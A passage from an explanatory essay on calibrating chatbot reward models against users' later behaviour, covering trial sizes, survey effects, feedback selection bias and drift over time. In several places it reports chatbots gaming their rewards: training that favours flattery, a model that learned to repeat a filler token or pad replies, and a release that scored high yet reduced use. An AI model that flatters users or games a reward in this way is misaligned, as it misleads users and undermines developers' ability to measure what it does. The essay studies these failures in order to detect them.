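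Pairwise accuracy is less informative, since it barely falls even when many labels are wrong. The corrected and uncorrected models will also pick the same winner in most pairs. If they disagree on 10 per cent of pairs, and users' later choices favour the corrected model in 60 per cent of those, accuracy rises by only 2 percentage points. A test set of 500 pairs would contain about 50 disagreements, and the share favouring the corrected model could easily fall anywhere from 46 to 74 per cent. About 200 disagreements would usually be enough to show that the corrected model is better. To get them, the developer could follow up 2,000 random pairs, or only 200 pairs on which the models disagree.

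Noisy test records can hide a real improvement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Meta in which three annotators judged each pair of chatbot replies. A reward model trained on unanimous labels and an untrained model both matched a single annotator's label on 59.0 per cent of pairs. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the trained model was right 70.9 per cent of the time and the untrained model 66.8 per cent. One user's later choice is probably at least as noisy as one annotator's label, so a small test that shows no improvement is weak evidence that there was none.

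The test on new subjects matters because a bias that affects labels on one subject may not affect them on another. Suppose flattery sways labels on career advice, with an overreporting probability p of 0.2, but has no effect on labels about medical results. A warm medical answer that wins 55 per cent of labels is then rightly ranked first. Applying the career correction would cut its share to 44 per cent and put the worse answer ahead.

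AI models are a risky substitute for users in these tests. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) asked four families of language models to write answers at four levels of popularity. They fitted a rule to these answers that predicted the level from logic, emotion and expression, then applied it to real answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. For all four families, the predictions correlated slightly negatively with real popularity (between −0.04 and −0.10). The language models had added explicit reasoning to make answers more popular, while real readers responded more to emotion and memorable wording. Votes don't measure whether advice is good, but a correction could similarly pass a test with simulated users and then fail with real ones.

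### Comparing two chatbots in a trial

The two chatbots in the trial should differ only in the reward. They should start from the same model, train on the same prompts and end up equally far from the starting model. The last condition matters because a correction often narrows the gaps between scores, which has much the same effect as raising β, so the corrected version might look better only because training had damaged it less. The developer should adjust β until both chatbots have the same divergence from the starting model.

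Nobody appears to have published this comparison. The nearest is a trial of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, by Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*. They trained a model to make 39 predictions about what a user would do next, such as voicing an insight, complaining or coming back another day. They combined 26 of these predictions into a score, used it to choose pairs of better and worse replies, and trained the chatbot on them. The trial ran for three weeks with about 6,700 users in each group. Compared with the existing version, the new one raised the share of users who returned after one day by 2.15 percentage points and the share who returned after seven days by 2.60 points.

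This is good evidence that a reward built from predicted behaviour can change real behaviour. It doesn't show that correcting labels helps, because the existing version wasn't trained on an uncorrected form of the same score. Nor does a user's return prove that the chatbot helped them. In simulated conversations, rewarding the chatbot only for getting users to agree with it produced 95 per cent of the combined score's gain in predicted retention. As with the GPT-4o update, judging a chatbot by return visits can reward flattery, so the trial needs a second measure that flattery doesn't raise.

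Zhu and colleagues chose which version to deploy by running simulated conversations and using another model to predict whether each user would return. They checked these predictions against 16 live experiments. When both the simulated and the live differences were statistically significant, the predictions got the direction right 86 per cent of the time. When the simulated difference wasn't significant, they did no better than chance. The simulation also predicted effect sizes poorly. Developers therefore still need a live trial, though simulation can help them discard bad versions beforehand.

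A trial also has to be large enough to detect a worthwhile improvement. If 40 per cent of users normally return (an invented figure), a trial with 6,700 people in each group has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 2.4 percentage points. The same chance of detecting a 1-point difference would require almost 38,000 in each group. A trial that finds no significant difference counts against the correction only if its margin of error rules out any worthwhile improvement.

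### Higher scores and actual use

We should expect even a successful correction to raise behaviour less than it raises ratings. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments in which a treatment had significantly strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. The average treated person therefore scored higher than about 75 per cent of the control group on intention, but higher than only about 64 per cent on behaviour.

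The smaller change in behaviour is roughly what we would expect if intentions predict behaviour imperfectly. The 1988 meta-analysis that Sun and Morwitz cite found an average correlation of 0.53 between the two. At that correlation, a rise of 0.66 in intentions would go with a rise of 0.35 in behaviour. Webb and Sheeran also included only experiments that had clearly changed intentions, which may have inflated the average change in intentions.

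The treatments in those experiments were attempts to change people's minds, but a chatbot trained to raise a score can do so in ways that users don't care about, so the shortfall can be much larger. Nie and colleagues describe an example from Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In week-long randomised trials, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased use. A reward model trained on users' conversations rated the replies of the other version, version 12, above those of the previous version 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 65 per cent for the successful versions. But use fell by 2.9 per cent among people who used the product at all.

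A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, preferred version 12 only 43.7 per cent of the time. Meta now treats a large disagreement between the two models as a warning and tries to keep win rates below 65 per cent. One failed release is weak evidence for that threshold, but the comparison is easy to make. A developer could fit the correction separately to two groups of users, train the chatbot against one of the resulting reward models and check whether the other model's scores rise too.

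This kind of failure happens because training produces responses unlike any in the calibration sample. In a simulation by Zhu and colleagues, one training method made the chatbot repeat a meaningless filler token. The model that predicted retention had agreed fairly well with live experiments, but it still forecast a rise of 7.0 points for this chatbot, compared with 5.7 for one trained by ordinary DPO. Another method more than doubled the length of replies without adding much content, and the forecast rise was 7.4 points. The reward model will usually overstate the improvement, because training favors responses that it scores too highly.

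Picking the best of several ordinary responses is safer, since the reward model never scores such strange text. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that benchmark scores predicted results well when a reward model only picked responses, but poorly when it guided reinforcement learning. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good chatbots. A correction that adds a few points to a benchmark score may therefore make no difference to the chatbot.

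Public leaderboards can't replace a trial either. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which drew on 2 million comparisons from Chatbot Arena, argues that some developers get more of the site's data than others and can tune their models to win there instead of making them more useful.

### How asking people changes what they do

Answering a survey can make people act more consistently with their answers. Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz (2005) call this self-generated validity in *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?* It is difficult to measure because nobody knows what unsurveyed people would have answered. The researchers first used data from surveyed consumers to predict the intentions that both surveyed and unsurveyed consumers had held before the survey. They then compared how strongly those predicted intentions correlated with later purchases in each group. Across three field studies,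 the correlation was 58 per cent higher on average among surveyed consumers. For example, if the correlation were 0.30 among unsurveyed consumers, it would be about 0.47 among surveyed consumers.

A calibration sample of people who gave ratings will therefore make the ratings look more predictive than they are, and the correction will be too small. Suppose the true value of p is 0.2, and flattering answers win 55 per cent of labels but only 44 per cent of later choices by users who gave no first opinion. If giving an opinion makes some users stick to it, flattering answers might win 48 per cent of later choices among users who gave one, and the estimate of p would fall to 0.13. Testing the correction on new people wouldn't reveal the mistake if the developer had asked them for ratings too.

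Psychologists call the broader phenomenon the question-behaviour effect. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour*, combined 116 tests and found that such questions increased the behaviour they asked about by 0.24 standard deviations on average. In one study they describe, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14 to 26 per cent. The effect was larger for behaviour that was easy or socially desirable, and one study still found it after 12 months.

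A question harms a pairwise correction if it strengthens existing differences between the two responses, but not if it increases behaviour equally for both. *A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question-Behavior Effect* (Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which asking people about their intentions to buy candy bars made them choose liked bars more often and disliked bars less often. The paper's own analysis of 104 studies found some support for each of four explanations, including that questions bring attitudes to mind and that people want to be consistent.

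Comparing two AI responses may change people's behaviour less than stating an intention does. In another experiment that Spangenberg and colleagues describe, asking about one new brand of ice cream changed behaviour, but asking about two new brands did not. They also cite evidence that questions about attitudes change behaviour less than questions about intentions. Neither finding involved AI, so a developer should measure the effect directly.

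The developer could do this by randomly giving each user one of two responses and asking only half of the users for a rating. If flattering answers do better relative to plain ones among users who gave a rating than among those who didn't, asking has affected the result. The developer should then estimate the correction from the users who weren't asked. Their individual opinions are unknown, but because the responses were assigned at random, the developer can still tell which one led to better behaviour.

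### Who leaves a record

Most users never click a reaction button or answer a follow-up, and those who do may have had unusual experiences. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed AI system whose feedback was 34 per cent positive, although an adjusted estimate put the share of satisfactory interactions at 83 per cent.

If dissatisfied people are more likely to reply, the overall average will be too low, but a comparison between two kinds of response goes wrong only if the reply rates also differ between them. Suppose 1,000 people get plain advice, 1,000 get flattering advice, and 70 per cent of each group are satisfied. After the plain advice, 5 per cent of both satisfied and dissatisfied people reply, so 70 per cent of the replies are positive. After the flattering advice, 5 per cent of satisfied people reply, but 15 per cent of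 dissatisfied people do, because they feel misled. That gives 35 positive replies and 45 negative ones, or 44 per cent positive. The developer would then correct for a 26-point difference in satisfaction that doesn't exist.

The correction can also be too small, because people who never discover that flattering advice was wrong have no reason to complain. A developer can't assume that the two errors cancel.

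The problem can't be detected from the replies alone, because the same 35 positive and 45 negative replies would arise if only 44 per cent of people were satisfied and 8 per cent of both satisfied and dissatisfied people replied. Morandi and Viswanathan found this problem in simulations where people with bad experiences were more likely to respond. A simple average of the feedback was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models given rough outside information about response rates were wrong by 4 to 13 points, but models without it were still wrong by 22 to 33. The most direct way to get this information is to pay a random sample of the people who didn't reply to give their feedback.

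Whether users give feedback can also depend on the type of response. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a satisfied user may not copy an answer, and that some responses are more likely than others to prompt an action. At Meta, Nie and colleagues found that users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but reacted to the final answer. A model trained on those thumbs-up clicks favoured wordy answers over questions, so using the clicks as the behaviour to predict would undervalue clarifying questions.

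People who choose to use a chatbot may also benefit from it more than others would. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people rated short supportive conversations with AI above those with humans mainly when they had initially preferred AI. An AI judge found no significant difference in empathy between the AI's replies to people who had chosen it and to people who hadn't. If a developer calibrates on volunteers and then uses the same conversational style with everyone, the results will probably be worse than predicted.

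### Changes over time

Users also become harder to please. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena between models that hadn't changed. For the same pair of models, the share of votes rating both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters who stayed on the site for at least a month also became harsher, so new voters weren't the only cause. But the ranking held steady, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change.

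Side-by-side choices should therefore stay comparable for longer than thumbs-up clicks or decisions to keep an edit. If a developer's old model flattered users and its new one doesn't, users judged the flattering answers when their standards were lower. Flattery will then look better than it is, and the correction will be too small. If only the new model flatters, the correction will be too large.

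One remedy is to keep collecting judgements on a fixed set of old responses. Any change in those judgements must come from the users or their circumstances, so the developer can subtract it from the change in other judgements. Chen and colleagues estimated monthly changes from other models' votes and subtracted them, which reduced the average rise for a model's own pairs from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

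An old reward model may judge new models poorly even if the rankings of old models are steady. Nie and colleagues tested a reward model trained on labels up to 23 September 2024. It judged 72.5 per cent of the pairs correctly in the September batch but only 56 to 58 per cent in the three batches from October to December. For replies that annotators judged while chatting with the AI themselves, accuracy fell from 61 per cent to about 50 per cent, the level of chance. Meta's chatbots and conversations had kept changing, so new kinds of response are a more likely cause than a change in taste. Adding each new batch to the training data restored most of the accuracy. A developer should also re-estimate the correction after each major release, and keep the old value only if it still predicts behaviour.

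### The sample needed and when to stop

The calibration sample has to be large enough to detect the smallest distortion that would matter. Suppose the developer knows almost exactly how often flattering answers win the labels, and users' later choices are close to evenly split. The number of pairs to follow up is then about

pairs = 7.84 × 0.25 / distortion²

where the distortion is the difference between the label share and the later share. The 7.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real distortion of that size and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Finding out whether the distortion differs between two subjects, such as careers and health, takes four times as many pairs in total.

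| Smallest distortion to detect | Pairs for one overall estimate | Pairs to compare two subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 11 percentage points | 162 | 648 |
| 5 percentage points | 784 | 3,136 |
| 2 percentage points | 4,900 | 19,600 |

If a fifth of users reply to the follow-up, the developer needs 3,920 invitations to detect a distortion of 5 points. This assumes that every invitation is about a pair with exactly one flattering answer, because other pairs don't count. If the developer chooses pairs at random and only one in ten is suitable, it needs 39,200 invitations.

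If each reply cost $10, an invented price, 784 replies would cost $7,840, which is little compared with a $500,000 annotation contract. The delay may matter more. Meta released eight versions in about nine months, so a follow-up after one week could still be useful. But Cursor can release a new version every five hours, so a week-old correction might describe a model that has already been replaced. When useful behaviour arrives that quickly and in that quantity, training on it directly makes more sense than using it to correct labels.

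Before paying for any follow-up, the developer can train a second reward model with the largest correction that seems plausible. Both models then choose the best of several responses to each of a few thousand prompts. Suppose they choose differently for 4 per cent of prompts, and the corrected model's choice is better in 60 per cent of those cases. The net gain is 0.8 per cent of prompts, or 80 better answers a month for a product with 10,000 monthly requests and 80,000 for one with 10 million. If the two models almost never choose differently, the correction isn't worth estimating.

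Behavioural data also help less with people who can already say clearly what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared AI models given a person's written instructions with models given data on that person's choices. The models with choice data matched people's decisions better for 46 per cent of participants and worse for 28 per cent. The two kinds of model did not differ significantly for participants who showed none of the behavioural biases the study measured. Experienced programmers who judge code they can run may be similar, and a developer would probably gain more by giving them time to test it than by correcting their labels afterwards.
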